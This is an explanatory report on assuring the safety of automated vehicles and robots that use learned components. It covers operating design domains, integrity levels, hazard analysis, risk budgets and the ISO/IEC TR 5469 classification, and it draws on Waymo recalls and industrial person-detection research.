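# Assuring the safety of automated vehicles and robots controlled by machine learning

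## Learned control, protective devices and the basic terms of safety engineering

Safety assurance means showing, with arguments and evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for the people who use it or come near it. This has become harder for automated vehicles and robots because learned components control more and more of their movement. Engineers fit the behaviour of a learned component, usually a neural network, to data instead of writing it out as rules. Makers now also want to use learned components in the equipment that stops a machine before it hurts someone. Safety engineering developed around relays, simple sensors and hand-written software, and its methods only partly apply to learned components.

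### Automation levels and what runs today

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out a common scale for how much of the driving a car does. At Level 0 the person does all of it. A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does. A Level 2 car handles both while the driver watches the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as a motorway jam, but a person must take over when it signals. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi that works within one city, does not need a person to take over and stops by itself when it cannot go on. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere a person could, but none is on sale.

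Level 4 vehicles now carry paying passengers. The world's robotaxi fleet has about 8,000 vehicles, mostly in the United States and China, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, served the public in 14 US cities at the start of September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In California, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying paying riders in part of Austin in early September. 虎嗅网's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026) counts 45 Cybercabs among the 420 automated vehicles that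 Tesla had registered in Texas. Driverless services still have staff. The Chinese operator Pony.ai, for example, has one remote safety operator for every 30 vehicles, according to the same article.

Driverless machines carry goods in factories and warehouses and work in fields, and manufacturers also sell four-legged and humanoid robots. The SAE levels for road vehicles do not readily transfer to these machines. Jean-Christophe Blaise of INRS, the French national institute for occupational safety research, explains in KANBrief's *Driverless mobile machines* (2025) that machinery falls under different laws and so must meet different design requirements.

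### From sensor to motion

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how its robotaxis use data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to plan their driving. A neural network called the sensor fusion encoder merges the data over time and outputs the objects around the car. A vision-language model, a network for images and text, runs alongside it. Waymo trained this model using Google's Gemini to interpret rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead, and the model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route, even if the lanes are free. A third network, the world decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate a trajectory, the path and speed the car is to follow.

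All three networks are learned components. A separate validation layer in the car then checks the trajectory, but Waymo does not state whether that layer is also learned. In most automated vehicles, ordinary control software converts the trajectory into steering angle and brake force. The networks on board are compact versions that Waymo trained to reproduce much larger ones, so a test result for a large model may not hold for the compact version in the car.

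Companies disagree about how finely to divide this chain. Tesla and the British firm Wayve favour one large network that turns camera images into a trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the two companies' designs differ less than the marketing suggests, since Waymo also trains its networks together, passing error signals back from the trajectory into perception. Separate modules still make checking easier. Engineers who know which objects were in a scene can compare them with the encoder's output, whereas a single network may not provide such an intermediate result.

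A warehouse robot that carries pallets usually has a shorter chain. Software estimates the robot's position on a map from laser and wheel-sensor measurements, a planner computes a route, and motor controllers follow it. Engineers can write all of this as rules, and many have. Learned components typically process camera images to recognise a pallet, a person or an unexpected obstacle, and manufacturers differ in how much they use them for planning. A safety laser scanner operates at a lower level than this chain and can stop the drive whatever the planner computes.

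### Control functions and protective functions

A control function makes the machine do its task, such as steering, planning a path or moving an arm. A protective function exists only to prevent or reduce harm, and the equipment that performs it is called a protective device. The simplest example is a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening that stops the machine when anything interrupts a beam. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat area and stops the machine when it detects an object inside a set boundary. Neither device classifies the object, so both stop the machine for a pallet just as they would for a person's leg.

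In the warehouse robot, separate equipment performs the two kinds of function, so a maker can replace the learned planner without changing the scanner. In a robotaxi, the same system performs both. SAE International treats crash avoidance at Levels 3 to 5 as part of the driving system, and a city street has no equivalent of a light curtain that could stop the car for every object nearby. The car therefore has to use the same learned perception to make progress and to avoid hitting pedestrians.

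Makers want learned components in protective devices because simple devices interrupt work unnecessarily. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a hall where both people and automated guided vehicles pass a fixed robot arm. A light barrier would stop the arm for either. The prototype instead uses three ceiling cameras and a neural network that distinguishes people from vehicles. The arm stops if the network detects a person but keeps running if it detects a vehicle, because a collision between the arm and a vehicle would injure nobody.

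Machine learning is also attractive for outdoor work, where rain, dust or tall grass can trigger a simple sensor and stop the machine unnecessarily. Beckers (2025) writes in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article in the magazine of the DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, that recognising people from camera images could help such machines run safely with fewer interruptions. The sensor maker Sick already advertises an outdoor product that it says prevents false alarms (Vollmuth, *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution*).

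### Failures, insufficiencies and integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protective equipment working correctly, including when parts of it fail. A scanner that detects its own broken cable and stops the truck is functionally safe in that respect. Engineers divide failures into random and systematic. A random failure occurs in hardware at an unpredictable time, as when a bit flips in memory. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or tools, such as a programmer's wrong sign, and recurs under the same conditions. Duplicate hardware helps against random failures, but it doesn't help when both copies run the same faulty program, because they fail together.

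Integrity levels are graded limits on how often a protective function may fail dangerously, meaning that it fails to protect when it should. General equipment uses Safety Integrity Levels (SIL 1 to 4) under the standard IEC 61508, and machinery uses Performance Levels (PL a to e) under ISO 13849. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the two scales correspond as follows. The last column assumes one machine running day and night.

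| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL | At the upper limit, one dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none | 1.1 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 38 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 114 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 | 11,400 years |

Person detection on a driverless industrial truck commonly has to meet PL d. At the upper limit, each truck would have a dangerous failure once every 114 years on average, so a fleet of 1,000 would have one about every six weeks. Cars have their own scale, ASIL A to D. Engineers assign the level based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. By these criteria, unintended steering at speed is usually rated ASIL D.

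Learned components are hard to rate on these scales. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, note that 99% accuracy, which is excellent for machine learning, is orders of magnitude short of what the highest levels require. Accuracy is also measured per decision, whereas integrity levels are defined by dangerous failures per hour. Suppose a robot meets a person ten times an hour and its network misses one such encounter in a hundred. With no other protection, the robot would have 0.1 dangerous failures per hour, which is 100,000 times the upper limit for PL d.

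Most of those misses would be performance insufficiencies, which are hazards that arise because the design cannot cope with the situation, even though nothing is broken. The network of Kurzidem and colleagues had trouble with a person crouching to tie a shoe and with one largely hidden by a box they were carrying. On a deliberately hard test set, it missed 1,897 of 7,532 marked people, about 25%. They calculate that the chance of missing a person in all of nine consecutive frames would be below 10⁻⁵, the figure they take from PL b, but they add that this holds only if the misses are independent. Independence is unlikely, because someone tying a shoe is still crouching nine frames later.

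The calculation also compares a probability per nine frames with a limit per hour. Even if misses are independent, the probability of missing the person in all nine frames is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. If a person walked up to the arm 20 times an hour and the system had only nine frames each time, there would be about 8 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, eight times the limit.

### Operating conditions, safe stops and the safety case

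No machine can handle all conditions, so its designers specify the ones in which it is meant to work. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD), and they include the roads or premises, weather, speed and traffic. Kurzidem and colleagues, for example, assume in their ODD that people walk no faster than 1.6 metres per second, which excludes anyone who runs.

When a failed part or conditions outside the ODD prevent a machine from continuing safely, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a suitable place. A robotaxi whose lidar fails might pull over to the kerb and switch on its hazard lights. Stopping is not always safe, however, since a car stopped in a fast lane creates a new hazard.

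A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given ODD. A robotaxi's safety case might include the claim that the car yields to pedestrians at night, supported by test results from unlit crossings. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the United Nations' technical regulation on automated driving as based on safety cases rather than a single pass mark.

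### Why learned components resist classical assurance

The specification of a light curtain fits in one sentence: if anything interrupts a beam, the machine must stop within a set time. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for "pedestrian", because a list of features will leave out cases such as a person in a wheelchair, a child in a costume or a worker half hidden behind a door. Kurzidem and colleagues see a paradox here, in that machine learning is most useful where an exact specification is impossible. The training data then serve as the specification, and any cases missing from the data are also missing from the specification.

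Testing cannot close those gaps completely. An inspector can test a light curtain in minutes by blocking each beam in turn. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, far coarser than a vehicle camera's, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of these would be noise, but those that could show a person are still far too many to test. Tests of a learned component therefore always cover only a sample of the possible inputs, and their value depends on how well that sample matches real use.

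Engineers can often infer from a few tests how ordinary equipment will behave in similar conditions. If a scanner detects a dark trouser leg at two metres and at three, it should also detect one at distances in between. This inference is less reliable for learned components because, as Beckers points out, very small changes in the input can have a large effect on the decision. For example, a shadow or a slight change of angle may alter the result.

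Faults in a learned controller are also harder to trace. When a hand-written program fails to detect a person, engineers can usually find the responsible lines and show that a correction removes the fault. A neural network's output depends on a great many numerical weights, and no single one corresponds to a requirement. Retraining may fix the observed failure but cause another elsewhere. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) conclude that adapting a validated network to a new task changes its weights, so the earlier validation no longer holds.

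Even a well-tested and unchanged network can receive data that differ from its training data, which engineers call distribution shift. Common image collections mostly show people standing or walking upright in everyday clothes. Images from a plant where staff wear full fire-protection suits differ from these, and new lighting or a change of season at the plant may also create a difference. The detection rate, the share of people that the network recognises, can then fall without any fault signal.

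Training a neural network usually involves chance, but the finished network gives the same output for the same input unless its designers built random variables into it, as Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues explain. It is therefore mostly wrong to call such systems random, as people often do. Their behaviour looks random from outside because a camera hardly ever delivers the same image twice and nobody can easily predict which small difference will matter. They also don't have to keep learning on the road. Under the new UN rules, an automated driving system may not rely on real-time learning that modifies itself, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

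Engineers can replay and study a recorded miss, which they could not do with a truly random fault. However, a miss of this kind behaves like a systematic failure. Running the same network on two computers guards against one computer breaking, but both copies will miss the same crouching worker in the same image.

### Two assessments from occupational safety bodies

Beckers judges that a rigorous safety proof for AI in machine protection is currently difficult, and that classical methods alone cannot supply one. His reasons are that laws and standards lack specific requirements and that the tests are very complex. ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 still apply to a learned protective device, but their methods transfer only in part. For now, he recommends using AI as assistance without counting it towards risk reduction, and he expects a full proof to become more likely as research and standards advance.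 His article dates from 2025, and the situation had changed little by April 2026, when Kurzidem and colleagues still found no consolidated standards for learned safety functions outside automated driving.

Blaise's warning concerns driverless machines in general, including those whose protective devices contain no AI. He writes that safety scanners cannot cover every situation that may arise as a machine moves, and that some machines are sold with a compliance label before they are fully developed. Their safety therefore still depends heavily on organisational measures, such as keeping the working area largely clear, putting up signs and training staff. These measures rely on people behaving as planned, and there is no longer a driver who could make up for a lapse. Blaise advises companies to define a machine's tasks precisely before buying it, analyse how goods and people move through the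 area, and record the ground surface, humidity, temperature and light in which the machine will have to work.

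## Setting the operating conditions, the hazards and the risk target

Before engineers can gather evidence that a machine is safe, they have to decide where and in what conditions it will operate, what could go wrong there and how much risk is acceptable. A test result means little without these decisions, because a car that passes every test in dry weather may still be unsafe in rain.

### Writing an ODD that the car can check

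Suppose a robotaxi company describes its ODD as "urban streets, rain up to a stated intensity, no flooded roads". A test engineer could not use this description yet, because each condition needs a measurable limit and a way for the car to find out whether it is within that limit. The table gives one possible version, with assumed limits.

| Phrase | Testable limit | How the car can check | How the check can fail |
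|---|---|---|---|
| Urban streets | Streets on the approved map with a speed limit of 35 mph or less | Position on the map | The map lacks a new diversion |
| Rain up to a stated intensity | At most 7.5 mm per hour, averaged over ten minutes | Weather service, rain sensor | The nearest weather station is dry while the car is in a shower |
| No flooded roads | No standing water deeper than 5 cm or of unknown depth | Cameras, lidar, flood warnings | At night, deep water looks like wet asphalt |

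The rain limit is the top of the "moderate" range in a manual for weather observers, as given in Barani's *Rain rate intensity classification*. Test engineers can now run the car in rain just below and just above this limit. However, the manual's ranges do not indicate how much rain a camera can work in, and spray from a lorry may block its view in much lighter rain.

Software can do part of the checking. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates the ODD and the current conditions, both written in a readable text format, into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then checks the conditions against the ODD. If the ODD limited rain to 7.5 mm per hour and the reading was 9, the solver would find that the car was outside its ODD. It can also find contradictions within the ODD, such as one rule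 that requires daylight and another that allows driving only after 10 p.m. But the solver relies on the values it receives, so the car would pass the check if its perception system reported a dry road where the water was half a metre deep.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the limits for the whole car also may not match those of its learned components. Two cars may drive through the same permitted rain, but low sun on the wet road could give one of them images unlike any in its training data. Combinations of conditions also create hazards. Rain of 6 mm per hour is harmless on a hill but may flood an underpass with a blocked drain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore recommends descriptions that record how things relate to each other, which a simple tree of categories cannot do. Companies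 do not yet have to use a common format. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the working group behind the new UN rules lists a taxonomy for ODD descriptions among the items left out of the first versions.

### When the car leaves its ODD

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The water swept the car into a creek, as reported in SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). The car's software did not treat possible deep water on a higher-speed road as a reason to stop.

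SFist suggests that Waymo over-corrected after its earlier cars stopped in traffic for small puddles. The article links to a video of one such stop but gives no evidence about the engineers' reasons. Even if SFist is wrong, stopping for every reflection would block traffic daily, while driving on through uncertain water may get a car swept away on the rare occasions when that is the wrong choice.

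When an assumption about operating conditions proves false, Ullrich and colleagues would have engineers either narrow the scope until the assumption holds or change the method. Waymo narrowed the scope the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. It was still developing the final remedy three weeks later, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

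Some cars still drove on flooded roads despite the new restrictions, and in May Waymo suspended service in six cities. One car in Atlanta stood in water almost up to its headlights (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). In November, Waymo also paused service in San Francisco after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

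If a trip lasts 20 minutes and the forecast gives 10 minutes' warning of a downpour, some cars will be carrying passengers when the rain exceeds the limit. The operator therefore needs a lower rain limit for accepting new trips than for finishing them.

Leaving the operational design domain (ODD) is worse when the car has no sign that anything has changed. In June 2026, Waymo filed a recall because its cars could drive at speed in freeway construction zones, which raises the risk of a collision (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Adding "no closed lanes" to the ODD would not be enough, because a car that failed to recognise the cones would not detect that it had broken the rule. An independent source,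 such as a feed of planned roadworks, could help. Engineers should also stage a few hundred departures from the ODD and record how often and how quickly the car responds.

### Two analyses of a pedestrian behind a van

Once the operational design domain (ODD) is fixed, engineers look for the hazards within it. For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van as a robotaxi drives past at 30 mph.

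ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, includes a method called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers list a function's possible malfunctions and combine each with a driving situation. They rate the combination for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). If the brakes do not respond in the van case, the pedestrian could die, so severity is S3. Cars pass parked vehicles on almost every city trip, so exposure is E4. Nobody in the car can brake instead, so controllability is C3, the worst rating. Together these ratings give ASIL D, the strictest level. The team then writes a safety goal, such as "the car must brake when a person enters its path", and everything needed to meet that goal inherits the level. Machinery makers use a comparable risk graph.

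The exposure rating and the resulting ASIL depend on how narrowly the team defines the situation. If the situation is "a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van on a wet evening", the rating may fall to E2 and the level to ASIL B. A reviewer can spot this when a long list of very specific situations all have low exposure ratings.

HARA under ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, but the car can hit this pedestrian with everything working. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 19.5 metres to stop from 30 mph. If the pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead, the car hits her at about 23 mph. The mistake was approaching the van too fast, since from 20 mph the car would have stopped in about 10 metres.

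System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can find such mistakes. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. They then check each command for four ways it could be unsafe.

| How a command can be unsafe | In the van case |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The planner does not slow the car before the van |
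| It is wrong in this situation | The planner steers round the van into the path of a cyclist |
| It comes too early or too late | The planner brakes only when the pedestrian's whole body is visible |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The planner releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in the lane |

Waymo's recalls include cases of this kind. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*). In STPA's terms, the command to proceed came too early. Rivers reports that other cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the command to stop ended too soon.

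For each unsafe command, the analysts ask what could cause it. The planner may treat the hidden space behind the van as empty, or the map may not mark a nearby school. The diagram can also include people, such as the staff who decide which streets the cars use at drop-off time. Based on the van case, the analysts might require that when a parked vehicle hides the kerb, the car drives slowly enough to stop for someone stepping out.

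In a similar collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school during drop-off. The company said the child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car drove cautiously enough given the time, the place and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The investigation includes how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, which a HARA limited to malfunctions would not cover.

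STPA does not estimate how likely an unsafe command is, and an analysis of a large system can list hundreds of them in no order of importance. HARA ranks hazards and assigns integrity levels that suppliers can work to. Each method covers something the other misses, so a team developing a robotaxi has good reason to use both.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

Both methods depend on what the analysts can imagine. ISO 21448, the standard for performance insufficiencies in road vehicles, deals with this limit by dividing all situations into four areas. Known safe situations are ones the team has examined and the car handles. In known unsafe situations, the team knows the car can cause harm. Unknown safe situations are ones the car would handle but nobody has examined. In unknown unsafe situations, the car can cause harm and nobody knows it yet.

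A crash in Taiwan in 2020 illustrates the last area. A car with driver assistance hit an overturned truck on a highway. Preliminary studies suggest that its cameras may have registered the truck's white roof as an overexposed part of the image, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Engineers had tested the system with many trucks, but overturned trucks are rare.

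"Reducing the unknown unsafe area" means looking for such situations before they hurt someone. Engineers search fleet recordings for hard braking and near misses, vary scenes in simulation, and study other companies' crashes. Waymo found the school bus incident through its own field monitoring. Each discovery moves a situation into the known unsafe area. The team then improves the car or excludes the situation from the ODD, and tests whether the change works. Excluding storms also removes storm hazards nobody has thought of, provided the cars stay out of storms.

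Nobody can measure the unknown area, but the rate at which a team discovers new types of hazard gives an indication of its size. Suppose a team has recorded 1,000 hazardous scenes and sorted them by type, and 40 of the types have occurred only once. A rule devised by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates that about 4% (40 in 1,000) of the next hazardous scenes will be of a type not yet on the list. The rule holds only if future scenes resemble those already recorded, so a team that has nearly stopped finding new hazards in Phoenix may find many in Naples. The JRC warns that companies develop many automated vehicles with data from the United States and China, which may not reflect Europe's narrow roads and multilingual signs.

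### Four risk targets

Some risk will remain after all this work, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Four targets compete.

The simplest risk target is to be safer than the average human driver. Every mile driven by a safer machine instead of a person reduces the expected harm, and crash statistics provide a benchmark. But the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a machine that only just beats it may be less safe than a sober, attentive driver.

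Supporters of a stricter comparison want the machine to match a careful and competent driver. This standard fits what other road users expect, and investigators can apply it to a single event without waiting for millions of miles of data. For example, they can ask whether a careful driver would have slowed down beside double-parked cars outside a school. But no statistics exist for this ideal driver, so experts must agree on how one would behave. The standard can also be too lenient, because a car whose lidar detects a pedestrian in the dark should avoid hitting her even if a careful human driver would have hit her.

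A third target is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is how ISO 26262 defines safety. Its supporters want each hazard judged on its own, so that a favourable total cannot mask a serious defect. However, people disagree about what is reasonable, and a company that decides alone has a financial interest in the answer. The draft UN regulation of January 2026 combines this target with the careful driver target, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

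The last target comes from British workplace law and requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. A company must add a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, a robotaxi that drives 300,000 miles in its life and has 0.02 serious-injury crashes per million miles would have 0.006 such crashes over its lifetime. If an extra sensor costs $500 and halves that risk, the company pays about $167,000 for each serious crash it prevents. Few people would call that grossly disproportionate, so the company should fit the sensor even if the car already outperforms human drivers. This target keeps up the pressure to improve, but on its own it sets no upper limit on risk, so a dangerous machine with no affordable remedy could still pass.

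### Whether a good average is enough

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is among those who argue that an automated vehicle can be safer than human drivers on average and still not be acceptably safe. The average can hide a specific hazard or a shift of risk from one group to another.

Suppose, for example, that human drivers on certain roads seriously injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and that automated vehicles driving the same miles would seriously injure 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 70, but injuries would double among pedestrians, who neither chose the technology nor benefit from its rides. Nothing suggests that this is happening at Waymo. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that, by the company's own data from 170 million miles, Waymo is 13 times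 safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. But the same article reports the flood recall, which was for a defect that existed despite the good average.

The counterargument is that delay also kills people. If human drivers cause 1,000 serious crashes a year on roads where automated vehicles would cause 800, then waiting three years for a better machine means 600 more serious crashes. The people injured in those crashes are just as real as the people a defect would injure, although nobody can name them in advance.

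This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it is weaker as a defence of a particular defect. Companies can often restrict a service without stopping it, as Waymo did on the day of the San Antonio flood. The estimate of 600 also assumes that automated vehicles replace all human driving on those roads at once, which the world's roughly 8,000 robotaxis cannot do. It makes more sense to require a better average and to set separate limits for each group of road users and each serious hazard. If a company's cars pass stopped school buses, it should then have to fix the problem or keep the cars away from school routes, whatever their total crash rate.

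### A risk budget for pedestrians

Engineers can turn such limits into a risk budget, which divides the permitted harm among hazards. All the figures in this example are assumptions:

- The car may have 0.02 serious-injury crashes per million miles in total.
- A tenth of this, or 0.002 per million miles, is for crashes with pedestrians.
- The car has five pedestrian encounters per mile, or 5 million per million miles.

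Dividing 0.002 by 5 million gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If each failure causes a serious injury, the car can fail in no more than about 4 of every 10 billion encounters, or once in 500 million miles. Many failures would be harmless because the pedestrian steps back or the car is moving slowly. If only one in 25 caused a serious injury, the limit would rise to one failure in 100 million encounters.

No practical test set can confirm the stricter figure directly. If a test produces no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of independent trials. Showing a rate below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ would therefore take 7.5 billion encounters without a failure. Checking them at one per second, day and night, would take about 238 years. Even a test set of one million encounters with no failures could only show a rate below 3 in a million, which is 7,500 times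 the budget.

Labeling errors are another obstacle. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a test set of 7.5 billion encounters contains 7.5 million errors, and engineers could not tell a handful of real failures from them. The encounters also have to be independent and representative, because a thousand recordings from one sunny crossing add little evidence about rain at night. Collecting that many encounters on public roads, at five a mile, would take 1.5 billion miles. That is almost nine times the 170 million miles in Waymo's figures, and a major software change would cast doubt on the miles driven before it.

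Engineers therefore have to spread the budget over several layers. Suppose the learned component misses one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, a separate emergency-braking system fails in one in 10,000 of those cases, and one in 25 of the remaining failures causes a serious injury. Together, these rates give 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ serious injuries per encounter. Testing whether the learned component meets its rate of one in 10,000 takes only about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

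The emergency-braking system is much harder to test, because it has to work when the learned component has already missed someone. Those cases, such as a person in dark clothing at dusk, are likely to be difficult for both systems. If the braking system fails in one of every 100 such cases, the car exceeds its budget a hundredfold. To confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 real misses by the learned component. Collecting them would take 300 million encounters, or 60 million miles.

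## Deciding which functions the learned component may carry

A risk budget gives each layer of a machine a share of the permitted failures. Designers must then decide which layers may contain learned components, and their choice determines how much they must prove. For example, a warehouse truck might meet people ten times an hour. If a network is its only means of detecting them and the function must reach PL d, the network may miss at most one encounter in 10 million. Showing this would take about 30 million test encounters without a miss. If a conventional safety scanner stops the truck instead, the network only affects how smoothly the truck works, and designers don't have to prove its detection rate.

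### Usage levels and technology classes

The international guide to this decision is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes a scheme with two scales. The first, usage level, depends on the AI's role. The table gives illustrative examples.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
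|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A camera network that stops a robot arm |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A network that looks for signs of wear in a safety scanner |
| B1 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A chatbot that writes code for an automatic stop |
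| B2 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | A chatbot that writes code for a fault display |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often a scanner must stop the truck |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because of separation and limits on its behaviour | A network on a separate computer that counts parcels |

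The second scale is the technology class, which depends on how well engineers can assess the technology. They can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of the task, but engineers can identify additional requirements and tests that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. One component can contain elements of several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

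The technology class and usage level together determine what a developer has to do. Class I technology can follow existing standards at every usage level. At levels A1 to C, Class II technology needs additional measures, and TR 5469 offers no solution for Class III. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, so a network that nobody knows how to assess may still run a machine if it cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may continue learning in operation.

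The camera network that Kurzidem and colleagues built to stop a robot arm is at level A1 because its output decides whether the arm stops. The network is Class II at best, and only if the developers find tests that make up for the missing specification. A robotaxi's perception network also fits A1 because the car relies on it to avoid pedestrians.

A warehouse truck's learned route planner is harder to classify. A separate scanner stops the truck, which suggests level D, but the planner can change how often the scanner has to act. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes this demand rate. Suppose the scanner fails to stop the truck in time in one of every 100,000 approaches to a person. With two approaches a day, this happens about once in 137 years. If the learned planner finds shorter routes through busy aisles and the truck makes 20 approaches a day, the same scanner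 fails about once in 14 years. To claim level D, the maker would have to restrict the planner, for example by keeping it out of those aisles.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and informs the operators, while an independent conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. The paper places the AI at level D and notes that this allows updates during operation. That classification is doubtful, because if operators trust a wrong forecast and react too late, the shutdown system has to act more often. This suggests level C, at which the AI could not learn during operation.

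### What the standards allow

According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software less predictable and harder to understand, verify and test. The paper adds that the standards for railways, process plants and machinery are equally strict, and that ISO 26262 allowed AI only because the standard did not mention it.

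This summary makes the rule sound broader than it is. The entry in IEC 61508 concerns the use of AI to correct faults and dates from the first edition in 1998, long before neural networks became common in machines. A developer can also use a technique marked "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor.

TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements, so a company cannot have a product certified against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to change this. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN. The British standards body BSI reports that a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. Part 3 gives application examples. It was a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC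 project record, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A committee draft can still change considerably before publication.

### Learned control under a conventional protective device

The easiest arrangement to justify leaves protection to conventional equipment. The manufacturer can then assess the protective device by existing standards and retrain the network without repeating that assessment, as long as the new version places no more or different demands on the device. TR 5469 also favors a design that tolerates failures over one that relies only on better AI.

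But a conventional device reacts only to what it can sense. A scanner that sweeps a flat area at shin height will not detect a person leaning into the truck's path from a platform. Staff annoyed by unnecessary stops may also shrink the protected area or switch the scanner off. This can show up in maintenance records as a sudden drop in stops with no change in the hall's traffic.

Developers can also put software checks around the learned component, but these can reduce performance too. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project for Hitachi in which the German research institute trained a simulated robot arm by trial and error. The arm had to move a workpiece to a target while a person entered the workspace in various ways. The researchers added several protective measures around the learned planner and evaluated 10,000 scenarios. Each measure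 increased the share of scenarios that ended safely, and combining them worked better than any single measure.

The arm also completed fewer tasks, because the measures sometimes intervened when the planner would have stayed safe without them. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but gives no rates, so a factory owner cannot judge how much work would be lost for each collision avoided. The result also comes from a simple simulated task. If limits are too tight, the learned component does little more than follow them, as TR 5469 warns, and the maker gains nothing from using it.

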